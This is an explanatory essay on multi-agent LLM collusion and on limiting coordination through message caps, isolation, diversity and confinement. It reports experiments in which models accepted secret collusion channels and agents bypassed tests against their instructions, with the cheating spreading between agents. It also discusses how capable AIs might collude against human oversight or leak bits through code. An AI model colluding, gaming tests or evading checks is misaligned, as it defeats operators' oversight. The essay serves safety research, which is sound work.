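# Limiting how well AI agents can coordinate, and what that means for collusion

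## Coordination, collusion and coordination capacity

An LLM agent is a large language model that takes actions through tools, such as running a program, editing a file or sending a message, rather than only answering questions as a chatbot does. Companies increasingly run such agents in groups. A group coordinates when its members fit their actions to one another, and a group that can do this for its task may also do it against the people in charge, which is usually called collusion. One response is to limit how well the agents can coordinate by restricting what they can say to each other, what they remember, how alike they are and what they are rewarded for. Adjusting these limits gradually only makes sense if the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree.

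*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons why one firm might put many agents on one job. Parts of the job may have to happen separately and at the same time, the job may be too complex for a single agent, or the firm may want a spare in case one fails. Software is also easy to copy, so a developer can spread the cost of training one model over millions of instances. Developers also train models to work in groups, because a large coding job goes badly if the agents keep overwriting one another's work.

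Suppose a company (the operator) uses three agents to maintain its software. A writer changes the code, a checker tests the changes and reads them for faults, and an approver decides whether they go live. The operator wants a good deal of coordination. The writer should tell the checker what changed, and the checker should tell the approver what broke. But the operator doesn't want the checker to pass a faulty change because the writer asked it to. Much of AI oversight is similar. Hammond and colleagues point out that several leading proposals for safe AI, including using some models to help supervise others, rely on the models not cooperating.

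### What counts as collusion

Hammond and colleagues define AI collusion as "unwanted cooperation between AI systems". They note that the word usually implies secrecy, and that economists distinguish explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, where they don't. They doubt that this distinction will apply well to agents whose communication may look nothing like ours. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Collusion*, a call for research proposals, uses nearly the same definition. This definition covers any cooperation an operator could object to, but an auditor can't use it to measure collusion until someone has specified which cooperation is unwanted.

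In 2023 Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues, in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, offered something more exact for learning agents. Their setting is a partially observable stochastic game, a model in which several agents act step by step, each sees only part of the situation, and each collects rewards. Let π stand for how all the agents behave in some baseline, π′ for the behaviour under suspicion, and U_i(π) for the total reward that agent i can expect under π, with later rewards counting for less. Then π′ is *weakly collusive* relative to π if there are at least two colluders and, separate from them, at least one victim, such that

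- U_j(π′) > U_j(π) for every colluder j, and
- U_i(π′) < U_i(π) for every victim i.

*Strong* collusion adds the condition that π and π′ are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour. The definition deliberately leaves out secrecy and intention. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* that collusion is harmful whether or not the agents hide it, and that leaving out intention avoids having to decide whether software intends anything.

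Whether the definition applies now depends heavily on the baseline and on how rewards are added up. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) applied the weak version to Cleanup, a game in which four agents collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. Once two of the agents had a private channel, the mean score of the other two fell from 5.54 to 0.32 per game. The pair's own mean did not rise (6.79 before, 5.87 after). The paper still counts this as collusion because the pair's cumulative score rose above its score in games without the channel. If only the before-and-after means were compared, the definition would not apply, even though the other two agents lost almost all of their score.

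Rose and colleagues object to the definition on more basic grounds. It needs a utility for every agent, and it is not clear that LLMs have coherent ones. It fixes who is a colluder and who is a victim, though an agent may switch roles during a run. It also counts only players as victims, whereas in the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, no agent was left worse off and the harm fell on an outsider. An analyst could add Hugging Face to the game as another player, but someone would then have to specify its payoffs, which reintroduces the operator's judgement of what is harmful. Rose and colleagues include a judgement of harm explicitly in their own definition. For them, a group colludes if its members have communicated, possibly through intermediaries or by watching one another's past actions, and then all take an action that an outside party regards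 as harmful. They would like to require that the communication *caused* the action, but checking that means rerunning events with the message removed, which is often impossible, so they require only a correlation.

Dictionaries tend to define collusion as a secret agreement, and one side of a 2026 online debate among people working on AI safety wanted to keep that definition. It fits the code team, where agents that divide up a coding job would tell an outsider about it, and a checker that has agreed to keep quiet about a fault would not. But OpenAI's agents, whose conduct prompted the debate, seldom tried to hide from people, and people still called it collusion. The definition also covers friends who secretly plan a surprise party, which hardly anyone would call collusion.

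The opposing side held that collusion is just cooperation we don't like, and it gave an example that the payoff definition handles badly. Suppose the writer tries to break into the operator's servers, the checker reports it, and a human shuts the writer down. The checker and the human are better off and the writer is worse off, so by that definition the two have colluded against the writer. The secrecy camp still had a good point that, as long as people have more power than AI systems, the most dangerous coordination would mostly have to be secret, so the definitions will often apply to the same cases.

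Collusion is cooperation among agents that works against the people or the objective they ought to serve. *Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* defines it more narrowly, saying that an agent colludes when interaction with other agents leads it to fail in its assigned role. This definition may fit the code team best, because the checker's role is to find faults and the operator can write that down in advance. Definitions like these depend on the purpose of the cooperation, but a limit on messages or memory restricts cooperation whatever its purpose. The checker needs the same skill to learn from the writer which lines are fragile as it does to learn which lines to skip. Training on legitimate group work builds that skill, and the situations where it is wanted look much like those where it isn't, so it seems hard to remove only the unwanted use. An operator who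 shortens the agents' messages should expect to lose some honest warnings.

### Capacity, propensity and opportunity

*Coordination capacity* is how well a given set of agents could align their actions in a given setting if they tried. *Propensity* is how readily they coordinate in unwanted ways when they are able to. *Opportunity* is whether the deployment ever offers something they could gain together at the operator's expense. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks for benchmarks of both ability and propensity. The European Union's code of practice for AI makes a similar distinction. According to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must consider a model's propensities and affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as its capabilities.

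Agents can have the capacity to coordinate, the willingness to collude or the opportunity to do so without having the other two. Three copies of a strong model that exchange messages freely have plenty of capacity, but they may still report every fault they find. A writer and a checker may both be keen to slip a change through but have no way to agree on which one. (One participant in the 2026 debate saw OpenAI's agents somewhat this way, as very eager to coordinate but easy to stop with simple measures.) If the checker has no say over what goes live, the pair gains nothing by colluding, even if both are able and willing. Some changes affect two of the three factors at once. *Colosseum* (2026), for example, measures the collusion that emerges when otherwise benign agents are given secret channels, which add both capacity and opportunity.

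Models' propensity to collude can change greatly while their capacity to coordinate stays the same. *Voluntary Collusion* offered models a private channel to a partner in Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, and varied only how the channel was described. When the offer called the channel secret and unfair, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted 6% of 50 offers, GPT-5.5 accepted 10% and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted none. When the offer left out the language about unfairness, all three accepted every time. Claude Opus 5 always accepted under either description. The paper notes that an adversary has no reason to label a collusive tool as unfair.

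That is a strong argument for working on capacity. If a limit holds even when the agents try their hardest, the operator does not need to guess how they are inclined, or how an unforeseen prompt might change that. Propensity still matters, though. The private channel opened only if the partner also agreed, so a single model that refused could block most of the alliances that other models wanted. One model's refusal rate is therefore not enough to predict how a mixed group will behave. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Oversight and Control* similarly argues that collusion is a population-level phenomenon, and that oversight designed for single agents may not scale to it.

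### Games, focal points and bits

An *equilibrium*, as used above, is a set of behaviours from which no agent gains by departing alone. Suppose two agents on the team check each other's code, and each can be strict or lax. If both are strict, each earns 1. If both are lax, they get through more work and each earns 3, but the operator gets bad code. If only one is strict, it earns 4 for catching faults and the lax one earns 0. Each agent therefore earns more by being strict, whether the other is lax (4 against 3) or strict (1 against 0). If the two meet only once, the only equilibrium is that both are strict, and the operator need not worry about collusion.

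In a *repeated game* the same agents play again and again, and can respond to earlier rounds. Each can stay lax while the other is lax, and turn strict for good once the other has been strict. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the current one. Staying lax is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Turning strict brings 4 now and 1 in every later round, for a total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). The lax arrangement survives if the first total is at least as large as the second, which holds when δ ≥ 1/3. So even fairly impatient agents can sustain it through *tacit coordination*, matching each other's choices without exchanging a message. This fits the definition of collusion in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), under which the agents earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, a third party does worse than it would there, and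 the threat of retaliation keeps the agents from deviating.

Many games have more than one equilibrium, and the difficulty is choosing the same one. Driving on the left or the right works, as long as everyone picks the same side. A *focal point* is an option that agents pick without communicating because each expects the others to find it obvious. Two agents that must open the same file in a large project without conferring would probably both choose the README. Hammond and colleagues showed how much such shared expectations can matter by training one GPT-3.5 model on the American rule of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on an Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The pair with clashing habits failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for the original models.

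A *bit* is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Naming one of eight equally likely files takes three bits, because 2³ = 8. The *channel capacity* of a means of communication is the most information, in bits, that it can reliably carry per use. In *Coordination Capacity*, Cuff, Permuter and Cover (2009) used bits to measure coordination. They asked which joint patterns of action a group can achieve when its links carry a limited number of bits. Suppose the writer is assigned one of eight equally likely files, and the checker, who cannot see the assignment, has to turn to the same file. They proved that the rate R of the link from writer to checker must satisfy R ≥ I(X;Y), where X is the writer's file, Y is the checker's, and I(X;Y) is their mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. Here that is three bits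 per assignment. At a rate of zero, the checker's choice is independent of the writer's file. The required rate is the same whether the checker uses the file number to test the file or to skip it.

Less comfortingly, the same paper shows that if nothing outside the group dictates any member's action, agents with a shared source of randomness and a plan made in advance can produce *any* joint pattern of actions without sending a single message. They need to communicate only to coordinate on things they could not all have foreseen.

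### Three tests for a quantity

This is an idealised picture, with known links and agents that use them as well as anyone could. To treat capacity as a quantity in a real deployment, an operator needs evidence for three claims:

1. Ranking: it is possible to put settings in order, from less coordination capacity to more.
2. Restriction: imposing a limit moves the system down that order, even after the agents have adapted to the limit.
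3. Harm: a lower place in the order means less harm.

Settings with only one link are easy to rank, since agents with three bits can do anything that agents with two bits can. With two links, a writer might be able to send two bits to the checker and one to the approver, or one to the checker and two to the approver. Each setting allows patterns that the other rules out, so neither ranks above the other. A cut in messages and a cut in memory have no common unit, so ranking them would require experiments in which agents try to coordinate and somebody scores how well they do.

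The restriction test is hard because agents seldom have only one way to affect each other. The *residual channel* is whatever means of communication remains after a restriction. The code team always has one, because the checker has to read the writer's code, and the code carries information. Agents that share a plan or habits may also need few messages, in which case a cap on messages removes less of their capacity to coordinate than it appears to.

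Harm need not fall in proportion to coordination capacity. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) models two sellers who take pricing advice from the same LLM, which has some internal bias towards high prices. The long-run outcome depends on how closely the LLM's outputs track that bias. Competitive pricing is the only lasting outcome below a critical level, and collusion becomes possible once the level is high enough. An operator who gradually lowers a parameter like this could see no benefit at first and then all of it at once. Harm can even rise as capacity falls. If a cap on messages keeps the checker from describing a fault to the approver, the team has less capacity to collude, but the fault still goes live. A fair test therefore has to count the damage from both collusion and lost cooperation.

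## Choosing which conditions for collusion to restrict

Every limit on coordination is likely to prevent some honest cooperation, so an operator would like to restrict only what collusion depends on. The usual starting point is a list of conditions in K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler was considering how people could get help with AI safety from question-answering systems far more capable than any human, without trusting any one of them. The systems could check each other's answers, but the checks would be useless if the systems colluded. Drexler replied that collusion needs certain conditions and that designers control them.

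The 2019 list has five pairs of conditions, each with one version that helps collusion and one that disrupts it. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler's restatement of the argument, has six because it gives communication its own pair. Drexler also claimed in 2019 that the potential for collusion falls as the number of actors rises, but the restatement claims only that more actors "can make" collusion harder.

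### Six conditions and the code team

Collusion is easier among *few actors*, because fewer of them have to agree and stick to the agreement. The operator of the code team could add checkers, but whether that helps depends on *sensitivity to defectors*, which is whether the plan fails when a single participant refuses or reports it. Suppose the team has three checkers, and each would go along with a faulty change with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If all three must approve, the change goes live with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If one approval is enough, the probability is 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, which is higher than the 0.2 for a single checker. So the operator should give each new checker a veto. However, vetoes also block more good changes. If each checker wrongly blocks 5% of good changes, independently of the others, the three together block about 14%.

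One reader of Drexler's argument objected that authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because a large circle makes it easier for a rebel to find enough allies. The arithmetic above also applies to this case, because a coup needs only some of the circle to join, just as a faulty change needs only one checker to go along with it when one approval is enough.

*Similarity* matters because the calculation assumed that the checkers decide independently. If they are copies of one model and either all go along or all refuse, the probability of a faulty change getting through rises from 0.008 back to 0.2. Drexler is concerned with shared histories and objectives, and proposes actors with different histories and adversarial objectives. The operator could buy checkers from different developers and reward each for finding faults that the others missed.

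With *free communication*, information can flow between any two actors. Drexler proposes letting it flow only through limited channels instead. For example, the operator could close the link from the writer to the approver and let the writer send the checker only the code and a short form listing the changed files. Cuff, Permuter and Cover's result explains why this limits coordination, though the writer could still pass information to the checker through the code.

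*Repetition* lets agents reward and punish each other, and *observable actions* tell them whom to punish. In the earlier game between two agents that review each other's code, the agents stayed lax if δ, the weight on the next round, was at least 1/3. If the operator keeps a pair together with probability q after each round, and otherwise brings in a partner that knows nothing of earlier rounds, the weight on another round with the same partner falls to δq. Agents with δ = 0.6 would stay lax if they were sure to meet again, but not if the operator split them up half the time, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is below 1/3. Hiding each agent's verdicts from the other also helps, as long as the agents can't work out those verdicts from their own scores.

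The last condition is *common knowledge* of the circumstances, which means that each agent knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on. A checker that is willing to pass a bad change still has to guess whether the approver is willing too. If the checker gains 2 from success and loses 8 from being reported to the operator, approaching the approver is worthwhile only when the chance that the approver is willing is above 8/(2 + 8), or 80%. The operator can keep the checker uncertain by not telling agents which models fill the other roles, how many checkers there are or which changes are planted tests. However, LLMs already have a lot in common because developers train them on much the same text.

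### Are the restrictive choices also good engineering?

Drexler claims that, for each condition, designers have ordinary reasons to choose the version that disrupts collusion. Competing systems propose better answers, and varied critics catch more mistakes. Sparse links between components avoid unwanted dependencies. Applying a fixed model afresh to each problem gives stable results and also leaves the model with no history to build on. Training each component on the information its task needs also keeps it from learning much about the general situation.

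*AI Safety Without Trusting AI* combines these choices in what Drexler calls the AI Agency Architecture. Generative models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in bounded steps, while other systems monitor budgets, milestones and compliance, and report to people. In the code team, several writers would submit rival changes, and a person would pick one after hearing from rival checkers. A separate agent would install the change, and another would report how it went.

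If Drexler is right, an operator gets much of this safety without sacrificing performance, and a competitor that skips the restrictions also gets a worse product. Current practice supports part of the claim. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a system in which a main agent starts sub-agents for jobs such as searching through files. Early versions gave the sub-agents the same tools as the main agent, which caused confusion over roles and conflicts when both tried to update the to-do list. To get the software to work, the developers then gave each sub-agent a filtered set of tools and an isolated context, and let only the main agent manage the list. *SwarmBench* (2026) includes similar separations in its definition of an agent swarm, in which an orchestrator creates sub-agents that have different roles, underlying models, tools and local contexts, and that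 report back to it.

But developers now also train agents specifically to work together, and the cheap way to do so often creates the conditions Drexler warns about. Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) is a tutorial on building agent swarms. In its exercise, four agents each receive a number between 1 and 99 and must exchange messages to put the numbers in order. The agents share one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and learn from a team reward. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西, in *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), reported that 75 training updates raised the team's success rate from 6.56% to 82.34%, while the amount of text it generated per attempt fell by 37.4%. Hugging Face puts the cost at roughly $50. This is a toy task, but its agents are identical, communicate freely and share an objective.

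Large commercial teams depart from Drexler's conditions in other ways, including by working over many steps instead of making a single-move decision. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot AI trained an orchestrator for its Kimi K2.5 model to start up to 100 sub-agents and coordinate up to 1,500 steps. The reward counts parallel work and completion as well as performance. The company deploys the next version, K2.6, with up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps.

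The condition on numbers depends on how many agents have to collude, so a system of three hundred agents may not satisfy it. If all reports go through one orchestrator, it may need no accomplices to hide a fault. Removing the orchestrator would not fully solve the problem, because centralised and decentralised teams are vulnerable in different ways, as Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) found in *Language model teams as distributed systems*. Large numbers also don't rule out tacit coordination. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) describes agents that converged on one of two meaningless options, although they were neither rewarded for agreeing nor told to agree. Colluders also need to settle on the same option, but agreeing to cheat takes much more than settling on an arbitrary option.

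Diverse teams are getting easier to build. *AgentJet* (2026) presents a framework for training teams whose members run on different LLMs, which is difficult in centralised frameworks. However, models that learn as a team acquire a shared history and perhaps a shared objective, the two kinds of similarity Drexler names. Dividing up roles doesn't guarantee diversity either. In *The Open Agency Model*, Drexler notes that the architecture describes roles and relationships, and that large, very capable models could fill any or all of the roles. An operator could therefore adopt this architecture and still use the same model in every role.

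Drexler's engineering claim looks fairly strong for separate contexts, separate tools and sparse links, but weaker for diversity, short interactions and opposed objectives. An operator who wants any of the last three will probably have to accept tradeoffs.

### Would much smarter agents find a way?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known pessimists about advanced AI, thinks the whole approach fails once the systems are smart enough. Yudkowsky says in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that 20 superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate with each other and not with humanity. In an exchange with Drexler, Yudkowsky added that if they can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to expect a designer to talk them out of it. They may well find a strategy the designer never considered.

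Giving AI systems different goals does not remove their incentive to collude. Suppose two systems each value full control of the future at 1 and anything else at 0. If they check each other honestly, people stay in charge and both get 0. If they collude and then toss a coin for control, each expects 0.5. They would be indifferent only if each valued the other's victory at −1, because the coin toss would then be worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone could build two systems with exactly opposed goals using today's training methods.

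Colluders must also be able to trust each other. *AGI Ruin* gives an example similar to the code team. A system that secretly wants only staples designs a machine, and a system that secretly wants only paperclips checks the design. The designer commits to sharing half of everything with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code, it can rely on the offer even though the two have never discussed it. Yudkowsky says that agents with human-level intelligence couldn't do this.

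Drexler did not think this was an argument against the proposal. He answered that dismissing a promising approach requires something like a theorem, and that an appeal to generic smart entities is no proof. He was opposing the claim that AI systems would collude under *any* arrangement, so he only had to show that *some* arrangement prevents it, and a critic who describes another arrangement that fails has not refuted him. *Reframing Superintelligence* also addresses the worst case. It argues that systems clever enough to infer one another's existence from scraps of information would also infer that some of the others are unlike them and have adversarial roles, and would conclude that deceptive collusion is risky or infeasible.

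Drexler's logic is sound, but it is of limited use to an operator, who has to decide whether one particular arrangement is safe. A similar arrangement that fails is useful evidence for that decision. The lack of a proof that agents will collude also doesn't prove that they won't. Yudkowsky conceded that relatively weak systems might not cooperate, but doubted whether people could do enough with them before stronger ones arrived.

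Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised two different objections to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He expects early advanced systems to be messy, so they will get little from reading each other's code and will have to judge each other by behaviour, much as people do. He also points out that realistic checks mostly don't rely on what the AI systems want. Developers can keep training and searching until they find a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals. On the code team, the operator would select a checker for its record of finding faults, without offering it anything. This answer is incomplete, because the training only works if somebody can tell a good objection from a bad one, and the checker may behave differently once it is in use.

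### Copies, rivals and large ensembles

A more immediate objection applies to teams made of copies of one model. In the review game, agents that met only once were both strict. But two copies may each reason that the other will choose as it does. They would then both be lax, because that gives them 3 each, while both being strict gives them 1 each. One of Drexler's critics concluded that copies that think this way have no reason to defect, and that nobody yet knows how to make a model treat its copy as a stranger.

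Drexler agreed that a designer must sometimes count several copies as a single source of information, so three identical checkers would share one vote. But he argued that some limits work even on copies. Restricting communication blocks any plan that depends on new facts. Without a shared clock, copies can't time their actions to coincide. An auditor can also restart a saved copy many times and vary what it sees, which makes some deceptions unwise.

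It is an open question how much copies of a model would act together. *ChatGPT-4 is more unified than one would have expected*, a contribution to an online discussion of Drexler's work, predicts that if a future GPT model took over the world, it would do so through a coalition of millions of copies, but adds that it isn't obvious the copies would coordinate well enough to amount to a single agent. Experiments on model similarity can test how much copies of current systems act together.

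Another argument in the same debate doesn't assume that the agents are copies or can read each other's code. It tries to explain why AI systems that are hostile to each other as well as to people would still ally against people, the weaker side. Its main analogy is two colonial powers that arrive in the same territory and hate each other far more than they hate the inhabitants. A clever local leader tries to play them off against each other. But the powers meet constantly and share a good deal of background, while the leader sees each of them only now and then. When the leader makes one power an offer, the other learns of it and makes a better one before the leader's next visit. In this account, the powerful parties need only communicate more often and more richly with each other than with the people they exploit, even if they have no loyalty to each other.

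This version seems the most useful for an operator because it suggests a remedy. A checker may exchange thousands of messages with the writer for every one it exchanges with a human. It would help to reduce its contact with the writer or increase its contact with humans, for example by giving each checker a direct line to a person who can act on its reports. The argument is less convincing as a prediction that hostile systems will always ally against people. Other participants pointed out that a system with even partly human-friendly goals might prefer an alliance with humans, and that coalitions of convenience tend to break up.

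The discussion of davidad's *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, an early draft of a plan for building advanced AI safely, includes a middle view. On this view, Drexler is right that designers can make collusion very unlikely, but only with large ensembles and careful design. Yudkowsky is right about two players without such constraints, whose probability of colluding is expected to approach 1 as they become more capable. The example given is debate, a proposed safety method in which two AI systems argue with each other.

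The same view supports giving AI systems jobs where they affect how quickly an answer is found but not whether it is correct. A conventional search program can let an AI suggest where to look first and still verify the result itself. A bad suggestion wastes time and is a poor way for the AI to send messages or gain power. The operator of the code team could use this approach wherever a program can prove that a change is safe, but much of a checker's work can't be proven this way.

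### Disagreements about capacity and about motive

Some of these disputes are about coordination capacity, and others are about motive, meaning whether the agents stand to gain by colluding and are inclined to try. The coin-toss argument concerns motive. Drexler can accept most of it, since *Reframing Superintelligence* already treats the components as actors that may have incentives to collude. He and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about capacity, in particular whether limits on links and knowledge still hold when the agents are much smarter than the designer. Christiano's doubt about reading code also concerns capacity, specifically how soon agents would acquire it. His point about selecting checkers through training concerns inclination, because the training is meant to produce a checker that objects even if it could gain by keeping quiet.

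The argument from copies combines motive and capacity. Copies may have no motive to betray each other, and their similarity makes it easier for them to predict each other's choices. In the colonial analogy, the motive is ordinary gain, and the outcome depends on relative capacity, meaning how well the agents can make deals with each other compared with how well people can make deals with them.

Acceptance rates like those in *Voluntary Collusion* are evidence about propensity, but an operator needs a test in which the agents try their hardest to coordinate to support a claim about capacity. A good result on such a test with today's agents doesn't settle the dispute with Yudkowsky, who expects the limits to fail later. To settle it, one would want to solve the problem of strategic confinement, which is to bound the harm from agents that make the best possible use of any channel left to them.

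The table gives a measure for each of Drexler's conditions, in terms of the code team.

| Condition that helps collusion | Technical measure | Mainly limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few actors | Add checkers and assign them to changes at random | Capacity | Little gain if one orchestrator or one approval decides |
| Insensitivity to defectors | Give every checker a veto and a direct line to a person | Both | More false alarms |
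| Similarity | Use models from different developers and reward them separately | Both | Training them as a team can make them alike again |
| Free communication | Allow only fixed links and short, structured messages | Capacity | The code is still a residual channel |
| Repetition and observable actions | Rotate partners, clear memory and hide verdicts | Motive | Copies may cooperate even if they meet only once |
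| Common knowledge | Give each agent only the facts its role requires, and mix in planted tests | Capacity | Models share much of their training text |

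## Restricting what agents can say to each other

The strictest way to limit messages between agents is to forbid them. If that has too many drawbacks, an operator can allow messages only between certain agents, make the agents fill in a form instead of writing freely, or cap the length of their messages. The loosest option is to let the agents write what they like and have someone read it. An operator can also combine these limits, for example by making a writer agent and a checker agent use a form but letting the checker write freely to a person.

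### Isolation

Isolation means stopping agents from communicating at all. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) uses the term "independent" for agents that work in parallel without exchanging messages. Isolation prevents bargaining and any plan that depends on facts only one agent knows. It doesn't remove a plan the agents already share or a habit they all learned in training.

The main drawback of restricting communication is that nobody catches mistakes. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) models this with agents that each do part of a job, where one wrong part ruins the result. If three agents each get their part wrong with probability 0.1, independently, the job fails with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, or 2.7 times the failure rate of a single agent. If a coordinator reads every part and catches 75% of the errors, the probability falls to 1 − 0.975³, or about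 0.073. The paper also cites measured factors of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centrally coordinated ones. In the model the factor can't exceed the number of agents, so a factor of 17.2 in a group of 17 or fewer would need an additional cause.

The operator of the code team could isolate the checkers from each other fairly easily, which would also help keep their vetoes independent. But the operator can't isolate the checkers from the writer, because their job is to read the writer's code.

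### Lampson's confinement problem

Computer scientists studied this difficulty long before LLMs. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) imagines a customer who gives private data to a service, a program that belongs to someone else. The service needs the data to do its work, but the customer wants to be sure that the program's owner doesn't get it. Blocking files and messages is not enough, because the owner has to receive a copy of the bill. If the service sets the amount, the amount can carry information about the customer's data. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill could reduce this leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", but that eliminating it would be much harder.

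One sufficient rule is total isolation, under which the service keeps no memory between jobs and never calls another program. Lampson called this rule "quite impractical", because even ordinary work depends on the operating system, which other programs also use. A looser rule allows the service to call other programs if the customer trusts them or if they are confined too. For the bill, Lampson suggested that the customer work out the amount and the service refuse the job if the amount is wrong, much as companies do with purchase orders. The service then can't choose the amount, so its owner learns nothing new from it. Controlling every other visible effect of the program in this way may take a lot of resources. If the customer can accept some leakage, Lampson's less demanding alternative is to limit the capacity of the remaining channels.

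In the code team, the code corresponds to the bill. The operator can't specify the code in advance, since producing it is the writer's job. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) considers a similar case, in which the customer can't reproduce the bill and can only check that it looks plausible. The customer then has only an upper limit on the leak, equal to the capacity of the channel multiplied by the number of messages. Schroeder de Witt interprets Lampson as advising the customer to reduce the capacity of such a channel as far as the job allows.

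Suppose each message from the writer can carry an average of at most 0.01 bit beyond what the task requires. Answering one yes-or-no question then takes at least 100 messages, and over 10,000 messages the writer can pass on at most 100 bits. If the operator cuts the capacity to 0.001 bit per message, the limit falls to 10 bits. That is still enough to tell the checker which file to leave alone in a project with 2¹⁰ = 1,024 files. Sending a tenth as many messages would lower the limit by the same amount, but a team that grows busier can easily send enough extra messages to cancel the reduction.

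This limits how much information agents can exchange, but they may still do great harm with a few well-chosen bits. It also covers only the channels the operator has thought of. Lampson doubted that there would ever be a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

### Sparse networks

A group of 256 agents has 32,640 links if every agent can write to every other, but only 768 if each can write to just six neighbours. Cutting links prevents direct deals between most pairs of agents and slows the spread of anything passed from agent to agent.

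Restricting communication between agents need not reduce useful work much. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) describes earlier findings that moderately sparse networks can suppress errors while preserving useful information. Debates between sparsely connected agents also used fewer tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read and write) without losing accuracy. The paper adds that changing the network usually changes the total volume of messages, so an improvement may come from less communication rather than from the pattern of links.

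How much these restrictions hurt performance depends heavily on the task. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) tested groups of 4 to 100 agents on several coordination problems, varying only who could write to whom. In a colouring problem, each agent has to choose a colour that differs from its neighbours'. Sparse networks of every type did well, because an agent needs to hear only from its neighbours. In a consensus problem, all the agents have to settle on the same answer. Only the fully connected groups did this consistently, and they took three rounds whatever their size. The sparse networks failed despite using more time and tokens.

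These results suggest that cutting links would make it much harder for a hundred agents to agree on a common plan against the operator, but would do less to prevent small coalitions. A deal between the writer and the checker is a local task that needs only the link they already use for work.

Bad conduct can also spread between agents through the permitted links, even if they haven't agreed to collude. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions told the agents not to get around the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it got around the tests to make the faulty one pass.

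Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents and ran each for five rounds. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent cheated every time, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

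The gap between 44% and 2% probably overstates the effect of a cheating neighbour, because Vaid didn't assign these neighbours at random, apart from the planted ones. In some networks, honest agents posted warnings, which gave the others a reason not to cheat and also left them with fewer cheating neighbours. The planted agent can't have started all the cheating either, since it had only six neighbours and about 21 of the 191 agents (11%) cheated. A separate experiment suggests that seeing honest teammates fail can also lead agents to cheat. When agents saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw no earlier work. The task mattered too, since on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

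The agents in these networks copied one another without agreeing on anything, so many people wouldn't call this collusion. The copying is still a problem for an operator who wants to restrict messages, because the cheating spread through the work itself.

### Forms and length limits

A form lets the operator decide what agents can talk about. Suppose the checker's form only lets it choose one of eight files, a pass or a fail, and one of four severity levels. The form can carry at most 3 + 1 + 2 = 6 bits. Free text can carry far more. As *Beyond tokens* (2026) explains, a token conveys at most log₂ V bits, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 16.6 bits, so a message of twenty tokens could carry up to 332 bits. Limiting the length of messages therefore limits how much information they can carry, but only loosely unless the messages are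 very short.

*MASBench* (2026) gives an example of a message form for agents in a simulated warehouse. Each message has a line with the sender's position, load, goal and intended action, a line with something the sender has observed, and one short sentence in the sender's own words. Software rejects messages that contain invented quantities or coordinates that the evidence doesn't support. Checks like these leave the sender little choice about the first two lines, so most of its remaining freedom is in the sentence.

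Agents can even do better without free text. In a maze task in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026), agents that exchanged unrestricted messages almost never succeeded, although one of the models, GPT-5.4-nano, solved more than 85% of the mazes when given the whole maze. Agents that exchanged only probabilities did better. *MAS-PromptBench* (2026) compared three message formats. Automatically tuning the agents' prompts improved their results by 1.6 points with free messages, 2.4 points with a few prescribed headings and 4.3 points with fully structured messages. The format with the largest gain need not have the best final score.

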